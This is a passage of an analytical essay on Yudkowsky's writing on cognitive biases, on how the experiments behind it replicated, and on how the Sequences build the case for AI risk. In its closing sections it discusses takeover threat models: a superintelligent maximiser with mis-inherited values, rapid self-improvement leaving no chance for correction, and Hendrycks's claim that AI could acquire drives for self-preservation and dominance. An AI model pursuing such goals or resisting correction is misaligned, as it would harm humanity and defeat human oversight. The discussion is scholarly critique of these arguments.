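or about 21%, even though every step is likely. But a story of safety is no better off. If someone says that developers will foresee the danger, governments will agree on rules, every laboratory will obey them, and so on through seven steps at 80%, that story also has a 21% chance. Yudkowsky's own example uses seven events at 90%, which all happen only 48% of the time. He mocks a reassurance about nanotechnology in which a United Nations commission develops it first, prevents its spread, and maintains a perfect defence forever.

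The 21% applies only to that story, and AI catastrophe could come about in other ways. Yudkowsky makes this point about extinction in general, which needs only one of many possible causes, and he notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. But there are also many ways to survive, and a failed safeguard is fatal only if nothing else would have worked. The result also depends on how one divides up the story. Merging two steps and still giving each remaining step 80% raises the result to 26%, and a critic can make almost any prediction look unlikely by adding steps. Multiplying the probabilities helps people who have not considered the steps together, but it doesn't test whether 80% was the right estimate for each step.

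Overconfidence affects those estimates too. Alpert and Raiffa found that, across a thousand answers, 42.6% of the true values fell outside ranges people had called 98% certain. Experts do little better. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way, each giving a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. When doctors were most confident that a coughing patient had pneumonia, they put the probability at 88% on average, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

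People who are almost certain about AI should therefore be less certain, whichever way they lean. Yudkowsky applies this to himself. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but now says this looks like "complete gibberish" and that he doesn't know where he got the numbers.

### Biases in caring and acting

Someone can estimate a risk correctly and still give it too little weight. One reason is the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by whether they feel good or bad. In one experiment, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. On average, they gave 10.4 to equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 to equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives. Saving 98% sounds impressive, while people have no obvious standard for judging 150 lives.

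Melissa Finucane and colleagues found the same habit in opinions of technology. When they gave people information suggesting that a technology such as nuclear power was riskier, people also thought it less beneficial, though the information had nothing to do with benefits. The effect also worked in the other direction. Yudkowsky recognises the habit in his own early optimism, when he expected more from AI than from any other technology and it gave him "not the least anxiety". The same habit would lead anyone who dislikes AI to overrate its dangers and overlook its uses.

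The second bias, scope neglect, is the failure to care more when more is at stake. William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to prevent it. Three groups read versions with different numbers of birds:

| Birds saved each year | Average offer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
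| 200,000 | $88 |

People offered only a tenth more money to save a hundred times as many birds. The usual explanation is that they picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how the picture makes them feel. Similarly, when the number of deaths from chlorinated drinking water in one survey rose by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to prevent them rose by a factor of four. Yudkowsky concludes that a disaster that kills everyone will not feel much worse than one that kills a fraction as many, so people have to use arithmetic to compare them instead of relying on their emotions.

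One could object that the offers should not rise in proportion, because a household that pays $80 for 2,000 birds would then owe $8,000 for 200,000, which few could afford. For AI there is a more serious limit, because scope neglect concerns how bad a disaster would be, not how likely it is. Someone who has learned to take large numbers seriously may also be easier to alarm with a poor argument if the claimed death toll is large enough.

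The last bias comes from social psychology. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. With three subjects in the room, someone reported it in only 38% of cases, and only 10% of subjects reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In another experiment, a student who seemed to be having a seizure got help 85% of the time when there was a single bystander and 31% of the time when there were five. People feel less responsible in a group, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

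Yudkowsky uses the smoke experiment to answer people who asked why so few were working on these risks if they were real. Perhaps, like the experiment's subjects, people were looking around to see whether anyone else was worried. This is a good reason not to treat general calm as proof of safety. It is a weaker reply to AI researchers who had thought about the danger and rejected it, since they were not just following other people.

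Yudkowsky uses nearly all of these biases to explain why people worry too little about human extinction. But Woocher (2008), who reviewed similar research for people who try to predict and prevent wars, found that analysts whose job is to give warnings will tend to overestimate the risks, while policymakers will tend to resist paying for prevention. If that also holds for AI, Yudkowsky was right to expect governments to act slowly, but as an analyst he should have suspected that his own estimate was too high.

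### How knowledge of biases can make people worse

Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people reason worse, although he doesn't apply this warning to his own estimate of AI risk. He cites experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading a balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. Those who knew most about politics were the most biased, because they knew more that they could use against opposing arguments. Yudkowsky notes that the experiments confirmed all six of Taber and Lodge's hypotheses. He says that a reader who now suspects them of confirmation bias has just used new knowledge to dismiss unwelcome evidence, and that he has harmed that reader by providing that knowledge.

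He therefore avoids teaching people the research on overconfidence until they have heard about confirmation bias. People are too easily tempted to remember how often experts are wrong only when they disagree with an expert. Someone who checks only opposing arguments for errors reasons worse with each new kind of error they learn to recognise.

The chapter ends with a second warning, that a person who knows the list of psychological errors can always find a reason to reject a true but unwelcome idea, because any such idea will resemble one of them. Yudkowsky's example is a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. Critics might call it hysterical or immature, but this would not show how often asteroids hit the Earth. He asks readers to refute an opponent's facts before they discuss the opponent's psychology. This rule protects people who worry about AI from being dismissed as believers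 in an apocalypse. But it also prevents them from using the chapter as evidence that AI is dangerous, because their opponents' biases don't show whether it is.

### What Hanson and Loosemore replied

Robin Hanson replied within a week in *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006). He called the chapter on biases "excellent" and used it to criticize the chapter on AI. Yudkowsky had repeatedly warned that people fool themselves about AI, and wanted readers to distrust their intuitions about what an AI would want. But Hanson thought Yudkowsky was relying almost entirely on "unarticulated intuitions" of his own when he concluded that a single AI could improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. Hanson accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to think it likely.

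This was an early test of the argument, and the result was not encouraging. Hanson knew the research on biases, admired the chapter and agreed that people should correct for their errors, but came to a different conclusion about the central claim. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how knowledge spreads and how fast a machine could add to it, which the experiments on Linda and the birds could not settle. Training might have made their debate clearer or more polite, but each man still had to form his own model of the future.

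Richard Loosemore, a member of SL4, objected to the psychology. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), he argues that people in ordinary conversation fill in whatever a question leaves out. If someone asks whether Linda is more likely to be "a bank teller" or "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement", listeners take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so choosing the second is not a mistake.

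The chapter's draft of 31 August, five days after Loosemore's message, contains an answer to this. It describes an experiment in which students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65% preferred to bet on green-red-green-red-red-red rather than red-green-red-red-red. This was a mistake, because the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, and it's hard to see how conversational habits could explain their choice of bet.

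Loosemore also discusses an experiment in which one group of students estimated the chance of a flood that would kill more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and gave a higher figure. He suggests that the first group never thought of earthquakes, but admits that he hasn't tested this. If he is right, the first group still underestimated the danger, but through a lack of imagination rather than a mistake in logic. The practical lesson would then be to think of more ways a disaster could happen, as well as to distrust detailed stories.

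His best point is that the fallacy can be misused against people who make predictions. Someone who gives five reasons to expect powerful AI may mean that any one of them would be enough, or that they support one another to some unknown degree. In either case, it would be wrong to multiply the five probabilities together and reject the prediction. The same problem limits how far the 21% calculation can be used to dismiss either fears or hopes about AI.

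### How the experiments have held up

Yudkowsky wrote in the first chapter that psychologists had already tried the obvious changes to these experiments and found the results robust. In the AI chapter he called cognitive biases "settled science". A few years later psychologists began to repeat famous experiments with larger samples, and many of the original results did not replicate.

The worst failures were in priming, the study of how a passing word or image changes what people do next. In the best-known experiment, from 1996, students who had read words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect. In a second experiment, the students walked more slowly only when the people running it expected them to. In 2014 a group of 36 laboratories retested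 thirteen findings on more than 6,000 people. Priming with pictures of flags or of money did not work, but anchoring was even stronger than in the original research.

Such results were exciting in the late 2000s because they suggested that people could free themselves from these hidden influences by learning about them. The 2006 argument did not depend on those results. The chapter comes closest to them in a section on how irrelevant information contaminates judgement, which rests mostly on anchoring. That section also includes a study by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which shoppers bought more tins of soup when a sign limited them to twelve each. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers, so his evidence now deserves less trust than the rest of the section's evidence.

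The biases the argument depends on have replicated better, though not equally well. Experimenters have repeatedly reproduced the Linda result, but it shrinks considerably when they ask how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description. Counts reduce the error here, as they did with the mammogram problem, which gives Loosemore some support. Overconfidence is also easy to reproduce when people give ranges, but it is weaker when they choose between two answers and say how sure they are. When Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated Finucane's experiment on a larger scale, they again found that people who thought a technology riskier thought it less useful. They did not reproduce the finding that telling people a technology had few benefits made them think it more dangerous.

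The example of the letter R has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman had used five consonants, all more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters and found that people's guesses roughly followed the true frequencies but were too close to the average. Ease of recall did not explain the pattern. The same tendency could partly explain the errors about causes of death, because people who guess too close to the average overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

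Field studies have changed the understanding of how bystanders behave. Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and reported in 2020 that at least one person stepped in about nine times out of ten. Someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. Each person may still be less willing to act in a crowd, but a crowd has more people who could act, and for a neglected risk, a few people acting may be enough.

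Economists have argued longest over the bird study, because large sums of money depended on the answer. After an oil spill, courts may help set damages by using surveys of what people would pay to prevent the wildlife deaths. The study appeared in a 1993 collection of research sponsored by the oil company Exxon after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Exxon had an interest in showing that such surveys were worthless, though this does not make the result false. Critics also noticed that the questionnaire had described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, so people who answered according to the percentages had little reason to see much difference.

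In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson argues that these surveys do not typically show scope insensitivity. Later results have been mixed. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. In the main analysis, the offers were 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one, and no other difference between sizes was statistically clear. Desvousges and two colleagues have argued that offers can rise with scope but still rise too little. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that Desvousges had misread their study. Whitehead (2024) was still defending his own criticism of Desvousges's work.

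Most of this dispute need not undermine the argument about AI, which requires only that people's concern grow more slowly than the number of lives at stake. The Norwegian figures are consistent with that, but they do not support the stronger impression left by the bird study, that people ignore numbers entirely.

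## 2006 to 2009: What the Sequences teach and how they lead to AI

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog essays for anybody who wanted to reason better, instead of the curriculum he had wanted for people who study existential risks. The 2015 book contains 333 of the essays and is about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

### How Yudkowsky wrote the essays

Sources date the start of the Sequences to either November 2006, when Overcoming Bias opened, or August 2007, when Yudkowsky began to post every day. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* lists seven posts for the rest of 2006. In one of them, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, Yudkowsky compares reasoning to a martial art that builds on machinery everyone has, though a reasoner's skill is harder to check than a fighter's. Yudkowsky (2008), on a web page he later updated, says he suspected he would write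 faster if he forced himself to publish daily, and calls the experiment a "smashing success". He kept posting daily until May 2009, by which time he had moved to Less Wrong.

He puts the traffic at about a quarter of a million page views a month. The number of readers must have been much smaller, since anyone who followed his links through ten old posts was counted ten times. He published quickly even for a blogger. GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong archive, lists his essays on evolution for 2, 3 and 4 November 2007, with 85, 68 and 105 comments. Each essay built on earlier ones, so Yudkowsky advised people to read in chronological order and published a graph of which posts depended on which. Rob Bensinger, who edited the book *Rationality* (2015), wrote in his announcement of it that the structure had looked more like "a complicated, looping web" than a line.

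AI seems at first to have been a small part of the blog. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists its common topics as psychology, microeconomics, statistics and decision theory, with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". One early admirer, in a 2007 post also titled *Overcoming Bias*, recommended the material but was puzzled by the official agenda of spending less effort on particular topics and more on being less biased in general. Yet in January 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that a single sentence about the future, in effect about AI, rested on 75% of his posts there. Both descriptions can be true if most of the posts supply premises without stating the conclusion about AI.

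### Beliefs, explanations and arguments

On 28 July 2007, just before the daily posts began, Yudkowsky described what he thought might be the foundational skill of rationality. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* opens with two people who disagree about whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. One says it does, because it makes the air vibrate, and the other says it doesn't, because no brain processes the vibrations. If they had left a recorder beside the tree, both would expect to hear the same thing on it, so they don't disagree about what happened in the forest.

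Yudkowsky's test for a belief is to ask what experiences it leads a person to expect or, better still, what it rules out. The belief need not be about experience. Someone drops a bowling ball from a building 120 metres high, next to a clock whose second hand points to the 12. Gravity accelerates falling objects by 9.8 metres per second every second, so the fall takes

√(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

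and the hand will be at about the 1 when the crash comes. Neither the height of the building nor the strength of gravity is a fact about clocks, but a person who believes both can't also expect the crash at the 3. Compare a student who has learned that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen, whom Yudkowsky made up, is "retropositional", and that one can tell because his books show "alienated resublimation". The student can pass the quiz and still have no idea what to expect on opening one of the books.

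Asking what a belief rules out is a challenge for anyone who thinks a sufficiently clever machine will be good. That belief has to rule out a very clever machine with a bad goal, so the optimist has to explain why nobody could build one. The test is just as hard on the pessimist. In 2007, the belief that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone ruled out almost nothing that anyone would see in the following decade. A superintelligence that turned out harmless without special effort would count heavily against the belief, but that evidence could only come much later.

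A month later, on 25 August, Yudkowsky turned to explanations that look complete but predict nothing. His example in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* is vitalism, the theory that living matter differs from other matter because it contains a vital force, or *élan vital*. A vitalist could say that a hand moves when its owner wants it to because of *élan vital*, and could give the same answer for anything else a living body did. Yudkowsky lists several signs of such an answer. It stops people from asking further questions, it has no working parts that anyone could describe, its defenders are proud that ordinary science can't explain the phenomenon, and the phenomenon remains as puzzling as before. He thinks the mistake is to suppose that a phenomenon can be mysterious in itself, when mystery is a state of the person who doesn't understand it.

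Readers noticed a small inconsistency in his argument. He had written that vitalism suffered a major blow when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using anything alive. If so, vitalism had ruled something out after all, and was an ordinary false theory. A reply in the comments conceded the point and suggested that theories of this kind forbid only the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. That seems right, and it makes the vitalists look less foolish than the essay does.

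People give the same sort of answer about intelligence. The sequence also contains essays called *The Futility of Emergence* and *Say Not "Complexity"*, after two words that people often use about minds. A programmer who expects intelligence to emerge once a program is complex enough does not know which program to write or what goals the result would have. Here too the lesson applies to both sides. If the explanation of how a machine would escape, win people's trust or build a weapon is always that it is superintelligent, the explanation provides no more of a mechanism than *élan vital* does.

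People also go wrong by deciding first and looking for reasons afterwards. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs are informative but not certain, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B hires him. He writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour and omits the rest. A "curious inquirer" lists the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Both name box B, but the arguer would have named box A if its owner had bid higher.

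The rule for weighing evidence by likelihood ratios shows what is wrong with the arguer's sheet. If he could have found three favourable signs for either box, a listener who hears only that there are three signs for box B would have heard an equivalent claim whichever box held the diamond. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the listener's estimate should not change.

In the comments on *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky said he meant the parable as a warning about one's own conclusions, and that a person who used it to dismiss opponents as clever arguers would be acting as a clever arguer too. A reader replied that it still matters whether the person one is listening to is a clever arguer. In AI, the obvious example is a researcher who decides to build a machine and then looks for reasons why it will be safe, as Yudkowsky himself had done until about 2002. Someone whose salary depends on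 AI being dangerous has the opposite incentive, and the Singularity Institute had been paying Yudkowsky since before he wrote the parable.

### Words and atoms

The argument about the tree comes up again in a group of 28 essays that Yudkowsky, in *Rationality*, calls *A Human's Guide to Words*. One of them, *Taboo Your Words*, takes its title from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using its name. The game ends the argument about the tree. If neither person may use the word "sound", one has to say that the air vibrated and the other that nobody had a sensation of hearing, and each can accept what the other says. Defining "sound" more carefully would have worked less well, because they would have argued over the definition.

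"Intelligence" is the word that most needs this treatment in arguments about AI. People who hear that a machine is intelligent tend to picture a clever person, with a person's curiosity and conscience. *Words as Hidden Inferences*, another essay in the group, is about this kind of unstated assumption. Without the word, a speaker has to state what the machine can do, for instance that it can find actions that bring about a given result in many different situations. Nothing about conscience follows from that ability. The exercise doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, and a speaker who predicts danger should also describe plainly what the machine would do.

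The essays on reductionism, the view that everything consists of simpler parts obeying the same physical laws, contribute more. In *Think Like Reality*, another 2007 post, Yudkowsky objects to people who call quantum physics weird. The LessWrong Wiki summarizes the post as "Quantum physics is not 'weird'. You are weird." Atoms behaved in the quantum way long before anyone existed to be surprised, so a person who is surprised expected the wrong thing, usually that small objects would act like little billiard balls, and has to change that expectation. In a neighbouring essay, *Universal Law*, Yudkowsky adds that the basic laws have no exceptions, and that an apparent exception exists only in somebody's model.

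If the laws of physics have no exceptions for brains, then thinking is something matter does, and no law limits it to biological matter. That makes intelligent machines possible in principle, although it doesn't tell us when people might build one. Reductionism also undermines the hope that a machine with an awful goal would notice that the goal was awful and rewrite it. In Yudkowsky's view, a machine consists only of its parts. If it rejects a goal, some part must have rejected it by some standard, and somebody must have put that standard there or built a process that produced it.

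Many philosophers reject part of this because they think a complete physical description of a brain would leave out conscious experience. Yudkowsky spends several essays attacking that idea, mostly by discussing imaginary "zombies" that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. The case for AI risk doesn't depend on his being right about this, because the danger comes from what a machine does. A philosopher who thinks computers will never feel anything can still consistently fear how they will act.

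### Evolution as an optimiser without human aims

Yudkowsky had concluded by 2003 that a process can steer the world towards a narrow set of outcomes without having any morality. In the essays of late 2007 he taught this through evolution, the one powerful process of this kind that his readers already accepted. *An Alien God* points out that animals look like the work of a designer with conflicting aims, since foxes seem built to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes. The designer would also have to be cruel. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that the wasps' larvae can eat them alive, though numbing the caterpillar as well would take the wasp almost no extra effort. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more calves, so a painless death wouldn't reduce the number of genes they pass on.

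These kindnesses never happened because there is no one to propose them to. A gene becomes more common only when its effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. Natural selection also can't plan. The human retina has its nerves in front of its light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot where the nerves pass back through the retina. An engineer would reverse the arrangement, but a mutation that turned the cells around without rerouting the nerves would leave the animal blind.

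*Evolution as God?* (2007), a hostile blog reply posted within a day or so of the essay, asked where the matter and physical laws that made evolution possible had come from. Yudkowsky doesn't answer that question, and for his purposes he doesn't need to, because a believer can hold that God made the laws of physics and still agree that natural selection operates without regard for elephants' welfare.

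Biologists themselves had misjudged it. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* Yudkowsky describes researchers such as Vero Wynne-Edwards who believed, before 1966, that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. A group with such restraint would survive famines that destroyed greedier groups, and so the restraint would spread. The trouble is that greedy foxes eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave. For a gene that makes its owner sacrifice something to spread,

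C / B < F

where C is the cost to the animal, B is the benefit to the neighbours, and F is how closely related the animal is, on average, to the neighbours who benefit. A gene that gives up one unit of food to provide a brother with three has C / B = 1/3, and since brothers share half their genes, F is 1/2 and the gene can spread. Foxes who share a valley are mostly not brothers. If F were 0.05, restraint would have to bring twenty times what it cost.

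Yudkowsky also describes a simulation in which altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, and groups of pure altruists did twice as well as groups of pure egoists. Each group had 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replaced 20% of the dead. Under these rather generous conditions, both types survived. When the groups had 50 members, or altruism reduced fitness by 6%, the egoists took over.

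Then in the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created suitable conditions in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting populations of flour beetles that had few adults. Instead of breeding less, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. This isn't quite the test Wynne-Edwards would have asked for, because Wade selected directly for small numbers, whereas nature would favor groups that survived a famine. But as Yudkowsky says, anyone trying to predict the result impartially should have thought of cannibalism early on, and the group selectionists had not.

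Yudkowsky explains why they missed it in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), which comes closer than any other post in the series to connecting biology with AI. When people look for a solution, their brains go straight to the kind they would like, without examining every possibility. Tribespeople short of food might agree to have one child per couple, but it wouldn't occur to them to have as many children as possible and eat one another's daughters. This saves time when people are choosing what to do, but when they are predicting what something else will do, they mistake the answer they prefer for a forecast. Told that evolution doesn't think as they do, they keep the forecast and find a new argument for it, as the clever arguer does for a conclusion he has already written down. Yudkowsky remarks that there is "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI", and says he has met people who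 do the same with machines.

All this prepares a reader for the claim that an AI need not share human aims, and *Thou Art Godshatter* adds an argument from evolution. In it, Yudkowsky asks why people invented condoms when natural selection shaped them entirely by how many copies of their genes survived. He answers that their brains contain a jumble of desires that used to lead to children, but no desire for copies of genes as such. So a process that selects hard for one thing can produce minds that want something else. In the same way, a company that trains a machine to please its customers could get one that wants whatever happened to go with pleasing them during training.

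The biology supports only "need not", because natural selection had no engineers who wanted a particular result, inspected half-finished animals and started again when they disliked what they saw. The warning about optimism has a counterpart, since people who dwell on disasters may jump to a certain kind of outcome too.

### Human values as many-sided

Yudkowsky set out the conclusion in *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009, near the end of his time at Overcoming Bias. Its thesis, which he says rests on three quarters of his posts there, is that a future not shaped by goals inherited in reliable detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expected readers to call this provincial and to ask why alien minds, with interests people can't imagine, shouldn't fill the galaxy with something just as good. He answered that he would be delighted with such a galaxy, but that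 wanting variety, discovery and strange new points of view is itself a human value, and a machine that lacked it would not produce them by accident.

He removes one human value at a time and considers what might result. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind without the wish for its feelings to be about something real might feel forever that it had just made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A machine that didn't value experience itself might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits that he is still somewhat confused about consciousness and doesn't know whether this is possible.

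Yudkowsky develops the example of boredom furthest, because boredom looks like something any intelligent being would need. He argues that most possible machines would try new things only when doing so was likely to improve their results. A diner who has just moved to a city does well to try many restaurants and then go back to the best. AI researchers call these two activities exploration and exploitation. A machine designed only to maximize its total score would explore as long as the expected gain outweighed the expected loss, and then eat the same meal every night. Humans get tired of the meal and keep wanting novelty for its own sake. According to Yudkowsky, natural selection happened to build them that way.

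This is persuasive about boredom. It's less clear that losing one value would cost nearly everything. Suppose the worth of a future depends on five qualities, each rated between 0 and 1. If people should multiply the ratings, a future with four perfect qualities and one missing is worth

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

but if they should average them, it is worth 0.8. Yudkowsky's examples are chosen so that multiplying feels right. He says only that more than one quality is of this kind, and that not every loss would be fatal. Philosophers have taken the idea up since, and the contents of William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) include sections called "Eutopia is fragile" and "Value as the product of factors".

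People's values differ at least slightly. If fragility is a general rule, and a powerful mind with slightly wrong values makes a worthless future, then so might a powerful human, or a machine that faithfully served one. A reader noticed that in Yudkowsky's own story *Three Worlds Collide* the human characters care about what happens to aliens who inherited nothing from human morality, which is hard to reconcile with "almost nothing of worth". Fiction is weak evidence, but most people would probably share the characters' reaction.

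### What else the AI conclusion needs

Someone could accept every general lesson so far and not be much afraid of AI. The lessons show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, and that people are prone to believe it does. To get from there to a probable catastrophe takes some further premises:

- **Capability.** People will build machines far more capable than themselves. Reductionism implies that this is possible, and says nothing about whether or when it will happen.
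- **Single-minded pursuit.** The machine will push the world as far as it can towards some fixed goal. *Value is Fragile* takes this for granted when it speaks of "expected utility maximizers". A machine with many weak or changeable aims would not tile the universe with paperclips, Yudkowsky's standard example of a worthless goal.
- **Failed inheritance.** Its makers will not manage to give it values close enough to human ones.
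- **No second chance.** By the time anyone notices, the machine will be too far ahead for people, or other machines, to correct it. Rapid self-improvement is the usual reason for thinking so.
- **Steep loss.** A nearly right goal will be almost as bad as a wrong one.

Yudkowsky argued for the fourth premise, rapid self-improvement, mainly in a separate run of posts, so someone who read only the essays on words and evolution would not have seen the argument. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected these posts with Hanson's replies. One of the posts, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, also appears in the 2015 book.

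Of the premises, the third has the least support in the essays relative to how much the argument depends on it. Yudkowsky writes of "the vast majority" of possible maximisers, and it may well be true that most possible minds would be bad to live alongside, but developers don't choose a mind at random. Most ways of putting together a few hundred tonnes of metal will not fly, yet airliners do because engineers search for designs that work. Yudkowsky could answer that engineers learned from crashes, and that nobody would survive a comparable failure with a superintelligence. That is a good answer if the fourth premise holds. If progress is slow enough to allow many small failures first, the third premise becomes much harder to defend. The premises are therefore not independent, because the speed of self-improvement matters to more than one of them.

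Later writers have attacked the use of evolution in particular. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes the argument that training will suddenly produce a system whose abilities race ahead of the training process, as human abilities raced ahead of natural selection. Because it concerns sudden gains in ability, it bears on the fourth premise but not on the point about elephants. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies to Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives for dominance and self-preservation. Their objection doesn't apply to the essays of 2007, in which Yudkowsky used evolution as an example of a mindless optimiser. His imagined machine turns people into paperclips because its goal is to make paperclips, and he would have agreed that one shouldn't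 project an animal's instincts onto a machine.

Yudkowsky was convinced by about 2003 that AI was dangerous, and he wrote the essays supporting that conclusion four to six years later. This looks like the method of the clever arguer, who starts from the conclusion, but it proves nothing, because a teacher who reached a result honestly also knows the conclusion before writing. Still, readers have reason to look for evidence on the other side. The essays contain far more on why people wrongly expect machines to be kind than on why they might wrongly expect them to be lethal.

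### The 2015 book and its preface

Bensinger arranged the essays for the book into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, in six volumes. Of the 333 essays, 58 had never belonged to a named sequence. He added introductions and a glossary, and MIRI let buyers choose their own price, including nothing. Bensinger put biases and beliefs first and autobiography near the end, so anyone reading straight through gets the general lessons long before Yudkowsky's account of how he came to fear his own plans.

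In the preface, dated February 2015, Yudkowsky lists his mistakes, roughly in order of size. The worst was not realising that the hard part of rationality is putting the theory into practice. The second was using impressive, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday ones, which are easier to practise on. A reader can test a new way of deciding what to do about a tedious job within a week, which is impossible with the values of a superintelligence. He adds that he wrote too much about belief and too little about action, organised the material badly, and expressed contempt too freely for ideas he thought stupid.

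He attributed the second mistake to having written "with the intention of helping people solve big, difficult, important problems" rather than to help them in their daily lives, which shaped his choice of examples. He doesn't name AI there, but it was one such problem, and he had been paid to work on it throughout. He regretted how he had taught but hadn't changed his view of the problem. He still thought that the same laws govern large and small questions, and that he had only picked the wrong questions to illustrate them. He wrote that CFAR was now repairing the mistake.

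Yudkowsky says the posts seemed to help a surprising number of people, though not reliably, and he still considers the result "better than nothing". Readers of the new book noticed that Bensinger's introduction opens with an abstract example, balls in an urn, a few pages after the apology for such examples. Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky uses the urn again later, and asked for better suggestions.

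### The essays as philosophy and as scholarship

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent* will probably remind a philosopher of logical positivism, the view of a group of philosophers in 1920s Vienna that a statement about the world means something only if experience could verify it. The well-known problems with this view are that nobody found a version of the rule that admitted physics but excluded nonsense, and that the rule itself doesn't seem to predict any experience. Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison. In the same essay he denies that only expectations of experience count as beliefs, since a brick contains atoms whether or not anyone sees them, and in August 2008 he wrote another essay called *No Logical Positivist I*. Some readers have asked what experience a moral belief is supposed to predict. The usual reply is that he was talking about matters of fact. That reply works, but it leaves the moral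 half of the Sequences without the test he recommends for the rest.

The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal critical of many hopes for technology, also made its strongest objections about values, in its report of a talk Yudkowsky gave at that year's Singularity Summit in New York. The writer objected that people don't agree on what the existential threats are, and that scientists cannot settle this for them because it involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality". The writer also thought Yudkowsky made people out to be far stupider than they are. The report asked what was so wrong with spending money on football, and argued that people who spent everything on avoiding extinction would forget what they were living for.

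The first complaint mixes two questions. Whether an asteroid or a machine could kill everyone is a question of fact, and a vote will not change the answer. How much to spend on preventing it depends on values, and there the writer has a point, which Yudkowsky's definitions already grant because they leave the choice of goals open. Football is the sort of thing a reader of *Value is Fragile* would want a machine to leave room for. The charge that Yudkowsky portrays people as too stupid is harder to answer, because a series about errors seldom describes the many occasions when ordinary judgement works well.

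In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for *Scientific American*, John Horgan complained that Yudkowsky's writing showed the arrogance of a self-taught man. Yudkowsky's answer about whether he was religious is unlikely to have changed Horgan's mind. He said that people who make a mistake should admit they were "not even a little right", and that humanity should take this attitude towards religion. In 2006 Yudkowsky had asked critics to refute an opponent's facts before discussing his psychology, and by that rule a charge of arrogance does not refute him. But arrogance does make it harder for a teacher to reach people. One reader of the 2015 book wanted to give it to a relative who was starting high school, but feared that her very religious family would take it away. Bensinger replied that the essays relied so heavily on religion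 as an example of a false doctrine that removing it would mean writing a different book.

One complaint about the essays' scholarship is that they make it hard to tell which ideas are new. Alfred Korzybski, for instance, was comparing beliefs to maps by the 1930s at the latest. A reader who thinks an idea began on a blog won't know to look up the objections others raised decades earlier. Less Wrong members discussed the problem themselves in September 2012, under titles such as *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*. Yudkowsky does give proper references for Darwin, for Wade's beetles and for the biologist George Williams, and a textbook needn't be original.

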